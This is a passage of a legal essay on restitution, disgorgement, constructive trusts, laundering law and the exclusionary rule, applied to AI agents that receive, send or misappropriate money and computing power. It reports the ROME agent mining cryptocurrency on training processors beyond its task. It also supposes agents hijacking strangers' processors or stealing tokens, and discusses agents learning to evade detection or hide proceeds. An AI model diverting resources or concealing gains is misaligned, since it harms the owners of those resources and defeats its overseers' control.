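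Sometimes the recipient was owed the money. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on an interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million, mostly its own money and enough to repay the whole loan. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge let them keep it under New York's discharge-for-value rule, which protects a creditor who receives what it is owed without notice of the mistake. Gilboa and Kaplan criticised that decision, and an appeals court overturned it in September 2022. The loan was not due until three years after the payment, and the court thought such a large early payment from a struggling company should have made the lenders ask questions. An AI agent that collects debts should therefore check when a debt is due, as well as whether it exists.

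### Change of position

A recipient who has honestly spent the money may be worse off if she has to repay it. English law first recognised a general defence for such recipients, called change of position, in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). Cass, a partner in a solicitors' firm, stole from it and gambled the money at a London club, which acted in good faith. The firm sued the club. Bets were legally void at the time, so the club had given nothing of legal value for the money and could not rely on the protection for good-faith purchasers.

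In the judgment, published on BAILII, Lord Goff gave the example of someone who receives a mistaken payment and, in good faith, gives it to charity. Making him repay it would be more unjust than leaving the payer without a remedy. The defence is not available to someone who pays the money away knowing the facts that entitle the claimant to it. Spending the money is not enough by itself, because the recipient might have spent the same amount anyway.

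The club had paid Cass his winnings, so it had not kept everything he staked. Goff found it hard to see why winnings paid on one bet should reduce what the club owed for another, but the Lords looked at the gambling as a whole. The club had to repay £150,960, the net amount it had won from the stolen money, because change of position protects a recipient only to the extent that her position has changed. A good-faith purchaser would have kept everything, since courts generally do not ask whether such a purchaser paid enough.

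Barry divides the defence into three requirements. The recipient's circumstances must have become worse, receiving the benefit must have caused this, and nothing such as bad faith must disqualify her. These examples show how the first two work:

- Phil Collins's company overpaid two musicians for six years. They had spent more freely as a result, but they tended to overspend anyway, so the court allowed the defence for half of the overpayment.
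- A pensioner who received £172,451 too much used £41,671 of it to pay off his mortgage. He had no defence for that part, because he would have had to repay the mortgage eventually.
- In *Lipkin Gorman*, Lord Templeman said that someone who buys a car with the money has a defence only for the difference between the money and the car's resale value. A Canadian court was more generous to a woman who had bought furniture.

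Trade Treasury Payments' *Payments made under forged arrangements* discusses a recent English case in which a third company deceived the investment firm Rasmala into paying $21.6 million to the commodities trader Trafigura. Trafigura kept the money because it had changed its position in good faith.

### When software spends the money in seconds

Suppose the translation agent spends the extra 180 tokens within thirty seconds, before anyone notices the error.

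| What the agent did with the tokens | Tokens spent | Reduction in the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a hosting bill that was already due | 50 | 0 |
| Bought computing power that it would have bought that day anyway | 40 | 0 |
| Bought and used extra computing power because its balance was high | 60 | 60 |
| Bought prepaid credit because its balance was high, with a resale value of 20 | 30 | 10 |

The principal would owe 110 tokens. She might owe more if the extra computing power produced something she could sell.

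Causation may be easier to prove when the recipient is an AI agent. An engineer can restart the agent from its saved state with a balance of 20 tokens instead of 200 and see what it buys, whereas nobody can rerun the musicians' six years with smaller royalties. A language-model agent may behave differently each time, so a court might need many runs. If the agent buys the extra computing power in only one in ten runs with the smaller balance, the mistaken payment probably caused the original purchase.

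It is less clear whether automatic spending counts as a change of position in good faith, since nobody decided to spend anything. The answer depends partly on what the defence is for. The law professor Peter Birks thought it protects people's freedom to spend what appears to be theirs, and *Outcome Responsibility and Autonomy* (Ward 2025) also gives autonomy a role. On that view, the principal's case is weaker, although she could say that she chose to delegate her spending. Barry prefers the view that the defence applies because the recipient no longer has the benefit. He points out that it probably covers a recipient who has the money stolen, and who has made no decision either. That seems the better view, and it means the defence does not require a human to have relied on the money.

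To decide whether a recipient acted in good faith, a court must still examine what somebody knew. In *Niru Battery v Milestone*, a bank lost the change of position defence because the employee who passed the money on had good reason to think it had arrived by mistake and did not ask the sender. If an agent writes in its log that a payment is ten times the invoice and then spends it, a court that attributes the log to the principal could deny her the defence too. If the agent never compares payments with invoices, its log won't show the discrepancy, and the principal may keep the defence unless courts expect businesses to make that comparison.

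A different defence protects intermediaries. Goff noted that an agent can defeat a claim if he paid the money to his principal before learning of the claim. He was thinking of human agents. An AI agent does not need the defence because nobody can sue it, but a deployer might need it. Suppose the 200 tokens first reach a deployer's wallet, and its software keeps a 5% commission and forwards the rest to the user. Of the 180 excess tokens, the deployer has kept 9 and the user has received 171. The customer can claim the 9 from the deployer but has to pursue the user for the rest. A principal who only moved tokens between two of her own wallets would not have this defence.

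Someone could try to exploit these defences by building an agent that immediately spends or forwards any money it cannot explain. A court could find bad faith in the design. The majority in *Quoine*, the Singapore case about mistaken prices in automated contracts, looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software, and the same reasoning would apply to a programmer who planned to keep money paid by mistake. Even without bad faith, if the agent buys things useful to the principal, she still has the benefit. If it sends the money to her friends, they have given nothing for it, so the payer may be able to claim from them.

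The problem is harder when a business has designed its software honestly. It might have the software invest every spare token within a minute because idle money earns nothing. The software will often spend a mistaken payment before anyone can discover the mistake, whereas a slower business would notice and have to repay. The payer's chance of recovery then depends on how fast the recipient's software acts. Dharmapala and Garoupa find that change of position can distort behaviour, and this looks like an example, since the business benefits from speed while payers bear some of the risk. Courts could reduce the problem by treating it as commercially unreasonable to spend large unmatched receipts immediately.

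### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde made a mistaken transfer that attracted wide attention. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* under the name pashpashpash, had given the agent an account on X and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. According to ForkLog (2026), he had told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money online.

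On 22 February a user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance and sent him its entire LOBSTAR balance, which was 52,439,283 tokens according to ChainCatcher.

According to Pash, the agent's session had crashed earlier that day because a software tool's name exceeded 200 characters. He started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It relearned its habit of giving tokens away but not that it already owned 5% of the supply, so it assumed its whole balance was what it had just bought. An X user suggested instead that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and misread a decimal point. That is less likely, because the agent sent its entire balance, which a thousandfold error would have matched only by coincidence.

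Reports of what the tokens were worth range from $40,000 to $550,000, mostly because they measure different things.

| Value | What it measures | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| About $250,000 | Market price at the time of the transfer | 0.48 cents |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got by selling | 0.08 cents |
| $440,000 to $450,000 | Market price after the publicity | 0.84 to 0.86 cents |
| Almost $550,000 | Market price later still | 1.05 cents |

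ForkLog gives the first figure, and the agent's own post at the time also mentioned a quarter of a million dollars. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the value at the time of the transfer at about $441,000. ForkLog gives almost the same figure for the value when it published its own article, so SolanaFloor probably used a later price.

The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes. There were few buyers, so his sales drove the price down. The price then recovered as the story spread, and trading fees helped bring the agent's wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day, according to Pash. Some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt.

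No court has ruled on the transfer. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) used the incident in August to introduce a review of trading platforms' terms for customers who use AI agents. It found that the platforms put the risk of bad decisions on the customer. Such terms would not settle a claim against the recipient, who is not a party to them.

An English court would have little doubt that the recipient was enriched, but it might struggle to say by how much. The usual measure is the price a reasonable person in his position would have had to pay. Buying 52 million tokens in such a thin market would have pushed the price up, so they might have cost well over $250,000, although he could sell them for only $40,000. He could argue that they were never worth more than $40,000 to him. The later rise in price should not count, because courts normally value a benefit at the time of receipt.

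The enrichment was probably at Pash's expense, since he owned the wallet. It should not matter that the tokens had been a gift to his agent, or that publicity later brought in more money.

Mistake would be the hardest point to prove. Pash himself had no false belief about the balance when the agent sent the tokens. At most he expected it to keep its gifts small, and English courts distinguish a mistake about existing facts from a wrong prediction, which is not a ground for restitution. So he would need the court to treat the agent's error about its balance as his own. The recipient could also argue that Pash accepted the risk of foolish gifts by telling the agent to have fun and promising it whatever it wanted. Georgiou's theory would help Pash more, because a man who asks for $320 and receives about 800 times as much can see that something has gone wrong. A German court could ask whether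 anyone had agreed to a gift of that size, though it would also have to decide whether the agent could agree to one on Pash's behalf. Under either approach, the recipient might keep the $300 or so that the agent meant to give him, unless the story about his uncle was false.

If Pash got that far, the recipient might argue that he had changed his position by selling for $40,000. If he had acted in good faith, that could limit his liability to roughly the $40,000, or less if he had since spent some of it on things he would not otherwise have bought. But he would have difficulty showing good faith after receiving so much more than he asked for, and without it he could owe the full $250,000.

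### Handling an unexplained payment

The translation agent could have avoided most of the trouble over the 180 tokens with a simple procedure that applies only to payments above a threshold the principal sets.

1. *Hold.* The agent excludes the unexplained tokens from the balance it can spend and, if possible, moves them to a separate address that the principal controls. Spending them after noticing the error would probably not count as a change of position in good faith. Keeping them separate also means that nobody will later have to divide a mixed fund.

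2. *Identify.* It compares the payment with its invoices, contracts and expected refunds. The principal may be entitled to some of the money, as she is to 20 of the 200 tokens. The agent also works out who paid, and does not assume that the sending address belongs to that person, because an exchange may have sent the tokens from a pool it runs for many customers. It should be wary of a message that asks for a refund to a new address, since a fraudster can read the public ledger and pretend to be the payer.

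3. *Report.* It tells the principal what arrived, when, and what it has found, and contacts the payer through details it already had. The principal is the one who will owe the money, so she should decide what happens to it. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that disputes over agents' payments will be almost impossible to resolve without a record of the instructions, information and warning signs behind each decision. The record matters for receipts too, because a defence may depend on when the principal learned of the mistake. If the tokens may be stolen, she should take legal advice before contacting the payer or sending anything back. In the UK, transferring money that one suspects comes from crime can itself be an offence without the authorities' consent.

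4. *Return.* Once the principal approves, the agent sends the 180 tokens to an address that the customer has confirmed and keeps the receipt. Paying the wrong person would leave the debt to the customer unpaid. If nobody claims the tokens, the agent keeps holding them. In England a payer generally has six years to sue, and the period starts only when she discovers the mistake or could reasonably have discovered it.

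## Disgorgement: giving up the profits of a wrong

Someone who receives computing power by mistake probably owes only its market price. If she sent an agent to hijack it, a court may instead order disgorgement, which means handing over the profits she made with it.

The usual remedy for a wrong is damages, which compensate the victim for a loss. Rogers (2007), in *Restitution for Wrongs*, describes the central idea of tort law as a duty not to harm others without justification, and the matching remedy as money that makes up for the harm. On that reasoning, someone who uses another person's property without permission but does no damage might owe nothing.

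The Washington Supreme Court decided such a case in *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen Co* (Mallery, 1946). E. L. Olwell sold Nye & Nissen his half of an egg-packing business but kept an egg-washing machine, which he stored next to the company's premises. Labour was scarce during the war, so the company's treasurer had the machine taken out of storage and used without asking Olwell. The company ran it about one day a week for three years. Olwell found out in early 1945, when he visited the plant and heard the machine running. He offered to sell it for $600, the company offered $50, and he sued.

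Washing the eggs by hand would have cost the company about $10 more for each day of use, so the trial judge awarded Olwell $10 a week for 156 weeks, or $1,560. The company objected that Olwell had no use for the machine, that it was undamaged, and that he should get at most a reasonable rent. The Supreme Court disagreed, although it cut the award to $900 because Olwell had asked for only $25 a month. That was still one and a half times the price he had wanted for the machine. Mallery accepted that in an ordinary claim for damages, the award would have had to bear a reasonable relation to the machine's value. But Olwell could choose to claim the company's gain instead, and a conscious wrongdoer has to give up the profit.

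The best argument for this result is that an owner is entitled to refuse. If the company had owed only Olwell's loss, it would have had no reason to ask him first, and his right to decide who used the machine would have been worth very little. One objection is that an idle machine did useful work during a labour shortage and nobody was worse off, but the company knew Olwell and could have offered him part of the $10 a day. That answer is weaker when asking the owner would cost more than the use is worth, as it may for a few seconds of computing power.

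### Net profit and expenses

Disgorgement takes the net profit of a wrong, which is the receipts it produced minus the legitimate expenses of producing them. The US Supreme Court applied this limit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets, in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). As the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Restitution Third* recounts, Charles Liu and Xin Wang raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors through a US immigration programme. The SEC alleged that they overspent on marketing and salaries and diverted much of the money to personal accounts and a company Wang controlled. The trial court ordered them to repay everything they had raised except what was still in the project's accounts.

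The Supreme Court sent the case back. Mann, in *Justices accept, but cabin, SEC's right to disgorgement in securities litigation*, identifies three limits on disgorgement in the Court's opinion. The SEC should generally return the money to the victims, each wrongdoer should normally give up only his own profits, and courts must deduct legitimate expenses. Liu and Wang had paid outsiders for things such as leases and cancer-treatment equipment, which might have had value apart from the fraud. But a payment that a fraudster makes to himself and calls a salary may just be part of the gain.

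The second limit matters when an agent's gains go to several people. When the refund-collecting agent drained a stranger's wallet, for example, the user received 95 tokens and the deployer 5, so the user would normally have to disgorge at most 95 and the deployer at most 5. A court might make them jointly liable if they had run the scheme together, as it could with Liu and Wang, who were married and may have shared the proceeds. In California, a person who only helped with someone else's breach of a duty of loyalty can also be made to disgorge. In *American Master Lease LLC v. Idanta Partners, Ltd*, Judge Segal describes the measure as the net profit attributable to the wrong.

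It can be hard to decide how much of a profit came from the wrong. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), a Kentucky man opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his side and lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits.

The same method could work for an agent that mixes hijacked and lawful computing power. Suppose it uses 300 hijacked hours and 600 rented ones to render images, which it sells for $3,000. Bandwidth and payment fees for the whole job come to $600, and the principal also pays herself a $400 "management fee". A court would probably deduct the $600 but not the $400, leaving $2,400. A third of the hours were hijacked, so a third of that sum, $800, would be attributed to them. The rent on the other 600 hours would not reduce the $800, because it was a cost of the lawful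 two-thirds. This assumes that each hour contributed equally. If the customer would have cancelled the whole order without the extra 300 hours, the owner of the hijacked machines could ask for more.

### Profit without loss

After *Liu*, courts disagreed about whether investors who had lost no money could count as victims. The US Supreme Court settled the question in *Sripetch v. SEC* on 4 June 2026. Ongkaruck Sripetch had taken part in frauds involving at least 20 companies with very low-priced shares. In some of these frauds, he and his partners bought a company's shares, promoted the company until the price rose, and then sold. He accepted that a court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he argued that it had not shown that any investor had lost money.

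The justices unanimously rejected his argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that damages measure what the victim lost, whereas disgorgement measures what the defendant gained by violating the victim's rights, so the victim need not prove a financial loss. He relied on cases about trespass and misused property, including *Olwell* and the cave case. In a third, a mining company allowed to carry coal from one area across the plaintiff's land also used its railway there for coal from elsewhere. The landowner admitted suffering hardly any damage but still kept an award of $500. In a fourth, tenants allowed to plough beet tops into the soil as fertiliser sold them as cattle feed and had to hand over the proceeds.

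These precedents fit the conclusion, but Mallery reached it differently in *Olwell*. He thought Olwell had to show a loss, and found one in the violation of Olwell's exclusive right to use the machine. Gorsuch could treat the same facts as a case without financial loss because he distinguished the violation of a right from its cost in money. Gorsuch's version is clearer because it does not require a judge to call something a loss when the owner is no poorer.

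Sripetch also objected that disgorgement is supposed to restore the status quo. Gorsuch answered that when a wrongdoer has gained and the victim has lost nothing, a court cannot put both back where they were. It must either take the gain or let the wrongdoer keep it, and courts of equity have traditionally preferred to take it.

*Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) notes that the ruling makes the law uniform across the country on this point. Congress added an express power to seek disgorgement soon after *Liu*, and the SEC argues that it no longer has to connect the profits to particular victims and may keep the money for the government. The Court did not decide whether that is right. It also did not decide what happens when a violation infringes no investor's rights, because Sripetch had not disputed that he infringed his victims'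 rights.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately about juries. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil cases that common law courts once heard, but not in those that belonged to courts of equity. Thomas thinks SEC disgorgement now counts as a common law case, because Congress listed it separately from "equitable relief" and gave it its own time limits. It also differs from the old equitable remedies, which usually required the claimant to trace property into something the defendant still held, or to show a relationship of trust.

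He added that in 2024 the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion but returned only $345 million to victims, which he thought looked like a system of fines. The comparison is less damning than it seems, because the SEC collected less than $6.1 billion and told the Court that it sets aside 88% of what it collects for distribution, though it could not say how much of that money reaches investors. Federal appeals courts have split over whether the remedy is legal or equitable, and a later case will have to settle the jury question. If Thomas is right, a jury might have to decide how much of an agent's trading profit came from a securities fraud.

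### The constructive trust

An order to pay over profits gives the victim only a personal claim against the wrongdoer. If he is insolvent, she may do better by asking for a constructive trust, under which the court treats him as holding a particular asset for her. She then has a proprietary claim to that asset, even if he is its registered owner.

*Wadsworth v. Talmage* (2019), an Oregon case, illustrates when people might bring such a claim. According to the complaint, Ronald Talmage promised to invest his clients' money but used later clients' funds to repay earlier ones. In 1997 he and his wife bought a property, RiverCliff, for $903,000, entirely with money from the fraud. Suppose a house bought this way doubles in value. A personal claim for the price would leave the fraudster with the increase, while a constructive trust would give the whole house to the people whose money bought it.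 If the fraudster had paid from an account that also held his own earnings, they would first have to use tracing to identify their share.

The justification is less obvious when the wrongdoer's gain never belonged to the victim. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that a company advising the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel held a secret €10 million commission from the seller on trust for those buyers. The trust removes the temptation to take secret commissions, but it also puts the buyers ahead of the company's lenders for money the buyers had never owned. If an agent uses hijacked processors to mine cryptocurrency, the owner of the processors never owned the coins either, because they did not exist until the agent mined them. The American Law Institute's 2011 restatement of restitution law would allow a constructive trust over identifiable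 property acquired in violation of the claimant's rights, and mined coins could fit that description. English courts have used these trusts mostly against people who owed the victim a duty of loyalty, and it is uncertain whether they would impose one where a stranger hijacked the victim's processors.

### Processors that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers have already reported an agent diverting computing power in this way. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba-affiliated developers built to write software and carry out other multi-step tasks. During training, ROME mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had set aside for the training. Its task instructions did not include mining, and the tasks did not require it. The diversion raised the team's costs and left less capacity for training. The paper gives no figures for the hours diverted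 or the coins mined, so any calculation of their value needs invented numbers.

Suppose an agent hijacks 1,000 processor-hours from a stranger and mines eight coins, which its principal sells for $200 each. She pays $100 in fees. She could have mined the same coins on her own older machines for $1,300 in electricity and upkeep. The stranger normally rents out processors for $2 an hour, but these would otherwise have been idle.

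| Measure | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss | Extra electricity used by the idle processors | $250 |
| Rental value | 1,000 hours at $2 | $2,000 |
| Saved cost | Electricity and upkeep for the principal's own machines | $1,300 |
| Mining profit | $1,600 from sales, less $100 in fees | $1,500 |

The saved cost and the mining profit differ because each compares the principal's position with a different alternative. If she had mined lawfully, she would have made $200, so hijacking the processors left her $1,300 better off. If she had not mined at all, she would have made nothing, so her gain is the whole $1,500. A wrongdoer will prefer the first comparison, but courts are wary of it, at least where the defendant owed a duty of loyalty. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to let such defendants reduce what they owed by arguing that they could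 have made the same profit honestly.

The owner in this example would choose the rental value, which exceeds the profit. That may be common with mining, since people would rent processors to mine if it reliably earned more than the rent. An English court could award a reasonable hire charge even though the processors were idle. In *Strand Electric v Brisford Entertainments* (1952), a theatre company that kept another firm's lighting equipment had to pay the full hire charge for the whole period, whether or not the firm could have hired it out elsewhere. If the principal still had the coins and their price had tripled, they would be worth $4,800, and the owner would instead want a constructive trust over them.

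The principal's knowledge also affects the choice. Under the restatement that Mallery quoted, a conscious wrongdoer must give up her profits, but someone no more at fault than the claimant may keep the profits she made by using the property. If the principal did not know or have reason to suspect what her agent was doing, she would probably owe the value of the hours. She could argue that they were worth only $1,300 to her, because they saved her that much. If she reads the log in March and lets the agent continue, she will find it much harder to keep anything it mines after that.

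If one company owns the processors, runs the agent and controls the wallet that receives the coins, no one owes anyone anything, because the company cannot be enriched at its own expense. It has paid for the electricity, lost some training time and gained some coins, and any remaining problem is for its engineers to solve. The result changes when different people fill these roles.

- *A cloud provider owns the processors and a laboratory rents them.* If the agent stays within the hours the laboratory has paid for, the laboratory has lost the training time. The provider has already received its rent, but it may have a claim if its terms forbid mining. If the agent uses extra hours, the laboratory may owe the provider for those.
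- *The coins go to an outsider's wallet.* The outsider has gained at the expense of whoever was entitled to use the processors, and that person can sue him. He may owe the profits as well if he caused the diversion or knew of it.
- *The agent runs on a deployer's machines while doing a job for a user.* If the coins reach the user's wallet, the user may owe the deployer. She could reply that the deployer configured the agent and was better placed to stop it.

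A company and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, so one can owe the other a debt. The debt may never matter while both are solvent, but if the subsidiary became insolvent, its creditors would have good reason to pursue whatever the parent owed it.

### Forfeiture and money laundering

Even after a wrongdoer pays the victim, the state may have its own claim to the proceeds of the crime. In civil forfeiture, the US government brings a case against the property itself and does not need to convict anyone. It must show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime in a way the statutes list, such as being its proceeds. In many cases "proceeds" means everything the crime brought in, without deducting costs, so forfeiture can take more than disgorgement would.

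Federal law protects innocent owners from forfeiture if they can prove their innocence. Someone who owned the property at the time of the crime must show that she did not know about the crime, or that she did all she reasonably could to stop it once she found out. Someone who acquired the property later must show that she gave value for it and had no reasonable cause to believe that it was subject to forfeiture. A principal whose agent steals tokens therefore usually cannot keep them merely because she did not know about the theft, since she gave no value for them. A principal who sold translations for the same tokens has a much better case.

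The UK has a similar procedure, called civil recovery, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. It also requires no conviction, and it protects people who obtained the property in good faith, for value and without notice of its origin.

Keeping or moving the tokens can also be a crime. The main US laundering statute, section 1956 of the federal criminal code, applies to someone who carries out a financial transaction with the proceeds of certain crimes, knowing that the money comes from some form of crime. That person must also have a further purpose or knowledge, such as intending to promote the crime or knowing that the transaction is designed to hide the money's source. Section 1957 does not require an attempt at concealment, but it covers only transactions of more than $10,000 that involve a financial institution. A five-cent purchase by an agent falls below that threshold but could still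 fall under section 1956, which has no minimum.

The UK offences are wider. Sections 327 to 329 of the 2002 Act cover concealing or transferring criminal property, joining an arrangement that helps someone else keep or use it, and acquiring, using or possessing it. Suspicion is enough, so a principal who suspects that her agent's tokens are stolen can commit an offence by spending them. She has a defence if she reports her suspicion to the authorities and gets their consent first. Someone who paid an adequate price for the property also has a defence to the charge of acquiring, using or possessing it.

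It is unclear whether an agent's suspicion could count as the principal's for these offences. Even if a civil court treated the agent's log as notice to the principal, a criminal court should be more reluctant to, because a conviction could send her to prison for something that only her software had detected. That argument no longer applies once she has read a warning in the log.

### Whom the penalty deters

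Disgorgement discourages wrongdoing by making it unprofitable, as judges often say, but only if the wrongdoer expects to be caught. Suppose a principal deliberately has her agent hijack processors for a profit of $1,500, and the owner finds out one time in three. If she gives up only the profit, and only when caught, she keeps an average of $1,000 per attempt. To bring that average down to zero, she would have to pay $4,500 each time she was caught. *Liu* does not allow the SEC's equitable disgorgement to include such a multiple, because that would be a penalty, so the rest of the deterrent has to come from fines and criminal law.

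Disgorgement is even less useful against carelessness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent will hijack someone's processors without its principal's knowledge, and she could prevent it by spending $100 on safeguards. If the owner always finds out but can claim only the $1,500 profit, she breaks even and has no financial reason to buy the safeguards. If the owner can claim the $2,000 rental value, she loses $500 when a hijacking happens. At a 10% risk, that is an expected loss of $50, still less than the cost of the safeguards. Her total liability would have to exceed $2,500 before they were worth buying. For such accidents, damages and fines matter more than disgorgement.

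Taking tokens from the agent itself will deter it only if the prospect of losing them affects what it does. A human thief usually wants the money for something, but an agent told to finish a task may treat the tokens in its wallet only as a means of finishing it. A court could then empty the wallet after the task is over without affecting anything the agent was trying to achieve. Even an agent that has a use for tokens will not be deterred if it gives no weight to a lawsuit that might come months later.

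Some designers would give agents more to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system in which agents keep themselves running by buying computing power and energy with cryptocurrency they have earned, without a human paying. An agent ordered to surrender its tokens could then be unable to keep running. If it takes that risk into account, it has a reason to avoid theft, but just as much reason to hide the proceeds or move them beyond a court's reach. The Algorithmic Corporation, the proposal for AI-run companies, relies on a similar stake and has the same weakness. It also seems unwise to make an agent care about keeping its wealth just so that courts can threaten to take it.

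That leaves the people behind the agent, and its training. In response to the incident, the researchers who trained ROME collected and generated examples of security problems and built a system that inserted hazards into ordinary tasks. A code-editing task, for instance, might include a shortcut that required changing protected system files. The researchers then produced model solutions that avoided the hazards, to use in later training. Such training can affect even an agent that is indifferent to losing money, because it changes how the agent acts.

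However, training can have the same weakness as disgorgement. If developers reward an agent for its final balance and subtract stolen tokens only when they notice the theft, stealing still increases the agent's reward on average, just as it is still profitable for the principal whose victims find out one time in three. The agent may also learn to steal in ways that the developers do not notice. Larger penalties would make theft less attractive, but they would also give the agent more reason to avoid detection.

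The person who pays may be unable to change the agent's training. A user who rents an agent can limit its budget and its access to other systems, but she usually cannot retrain the model. If a court orders her to surrender the profits, the order puts financial pressure on the developer only if she can recover the money from the developer or takes her business elsewhere. A developer that earns a flat subscription fee may have no profit attributable to the hijacked processors, so disgorgement would take nothing from it. Making that developer pay would require a damages claim, a regulatory fine or a term in its contract with the user.

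## The fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree rule and information wrongly obtained

Wrongly obtained information is harder to return than money because a court cannot make anyone forget it. If an agent copies a rival's price list, its principal can delete the copy, but what the agent has already worked out from it may survive in a bid or a set of notes. US criminal courts face a similar problem when the police learn something through an illegal search. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally cannot use the evidence the search produced. The fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree rule extends the ban to evidence the police found by using what they learned from the search.

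### How the rule developed

In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at home. While they were in custody, officials went to their company's office without a warrant and took all its books and papers. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, but prosecutors had already copied them and used the copies to prepare a new indictment. They then sought the originals by subpoena (a legal order to produce documents). When the company refused, the trial court fined it $250 and ordered Frederick jailed until he complied.

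The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the government could use what it had learned illegally to request the same papers properly, the ban on illegal searches would only make it take two steps instead of one. But the government could still prove the facts in the papers if it learned them from an independent source, because they had not become "sacred and inaccessible".

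The rule got its name from *Nardone v. United States* (1939), which concerned smugglers whose telephones federal agents had tapped in breach of a statute. At their second trial the prosecution did not present the calls as evidence, but the judge refused to let the defence ask what other use it had made of them. Justice Felix Frankfurter held that the defendants must have a chance to show that much of the case against them was "a fruit of the poisonous tree". The government could then try to prove that its evidence had a separate origin. He also accepted that the connection between the illegal act and the evidence could become too weak to justify excluding it.

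*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) involved a longer chain of events. Acting on a tip from a man they had just arrested, narcotics agents went to James Wah Toy's laundry in San Francisco at six in the morning. Toy ran, and the agents broke in, chased him to his bedroom and handcuffed him. They did not have enough evidence to arrest him. Toy told them that Johnny Yee had been selling heroin. Yee gave the agents just under an ounce and said he had got it from Toy and Wong Sun. The agents then arrested Wong Sun, also illegally.

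The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use Toy's words or Yee's heroin against Toy, because both came from the break-in. But they could use a statement that Wong Sun made when he came back voluntarily several days after his release. The Court asked whether the agents had obtained the evidence by exploiting the illegal act, or by means distinct enough to remove the taint. Causation alone was not enough to exclude the statement, since Wong Sun would probably never have made it if the agents had not arrested him.

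### Three ways to break the chain

*Murray v. United States* (1988) concerned the independent source that Holmes mentioned. Federal agents watching a Boston warehouse forced their way in and saw wrapped bales. They left without touching the bales and applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry. They returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales of marijuana. The Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if what the agents saw had neither prompted them to seek the warrant nor influenced the magistrate who issued it. It sent the case back for a finding on whether the agents would have sought the warrant if they had not entered first. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the ruling would encourage the police to look first and get a warrant only if they found something.

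The inevitable discovery doctrine allows the second lawful route to be hypothetical. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), police in Iowa were driving Robert Williams, a suspect in the murder of a ten-year-old girl, to another city. They had promised his lawyer not to question him on the way, but a detective mentioned that snow was forecast that night and said the girl's parents should be entitled to a Christian burial for her. Williams then led the police to her body. About 200 volunteers had been searching the area and were two and a half miles away when the police called off the search. The Court allowed evidence about the body because the volunteers would have found it soon anyway. The prosecution must show that lawful discovery was more likely than not.

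Attenuation, by contrast, applies when the evidence does come from the illegal act but something important happens in between. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a detective stopped a man leaving a house he suspected was used for drug dealing, but he had no adequate reason to suspect the man himself. A records check revealed an outstanding warrant for a traffic offence, so the detective arrested and searched him, and found methamphetamine. The Court weighed three factors from *Brown v. Illinois* (1975): the time that had passed, any intervening event, and how deliberate and serious the misconduct was. Only minutes had passed, which favoured exclusion, but the Court allowed the evidence by five to three because the warrant predated the stop and the detective had been at most negligent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that finding a warrant after an illegal stop was hardly surprising when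 government databases listed more than 7.8 million of them.

### Good faith and the right to object

Courts also admit evidence if the police reasonably believed that they were acting lawfully. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), officers found drugs while searching several homes under a warrant that a judge should not have issued. The Court let prosecutors use the drugs because excluding them would not change how careful officers behave. *Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this rule to a clerical error. Officers arrested a man carrying methamphetamine because a police database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months earlier. The Court allowed the evidence because the mistake was isolated and only negligent.

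A defendant can object only if the search violated his own rights. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), a private investigator working with US tax officials had a Bahamian banker's briefcase taken from an apartment while the banker was out at dinner, and officials photographed some 400 documents. The documents led them to evidence against Jack Payner, one of the bank's customers. The officials had deliberately broken the law, but the briefcase was not Payner's, so the government could use the evidence against him.

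The rule applies to the government, not to private people. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had broken into a man's office safe and desk and taken his papers. The Justice Department was not involved in the theft, and the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the papers they received. If a company's AI agent steals a file, the rule will not ordinarily stop prosecutors from using it, unless the company was acting for the government. The rule also will not stop the company from using the file in business, although trade-secret law or a contract might.

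The rule also has nothing to do with ownership. Toy could keep Yee's heroin out of his own trial, but he had no right to receive the drug. Silverthorne's company got its books back because it owned them. The exclusionary rule applied to what the government had learned from them.

### True evidence and deterrence

The main objection to the rule is that it makes courts exclude true information, such as the fact that police found heroin during an illegal search. In 1926 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained that under such a rule "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered". The freed criminal may then hurt someone who had nothing to do with the search.

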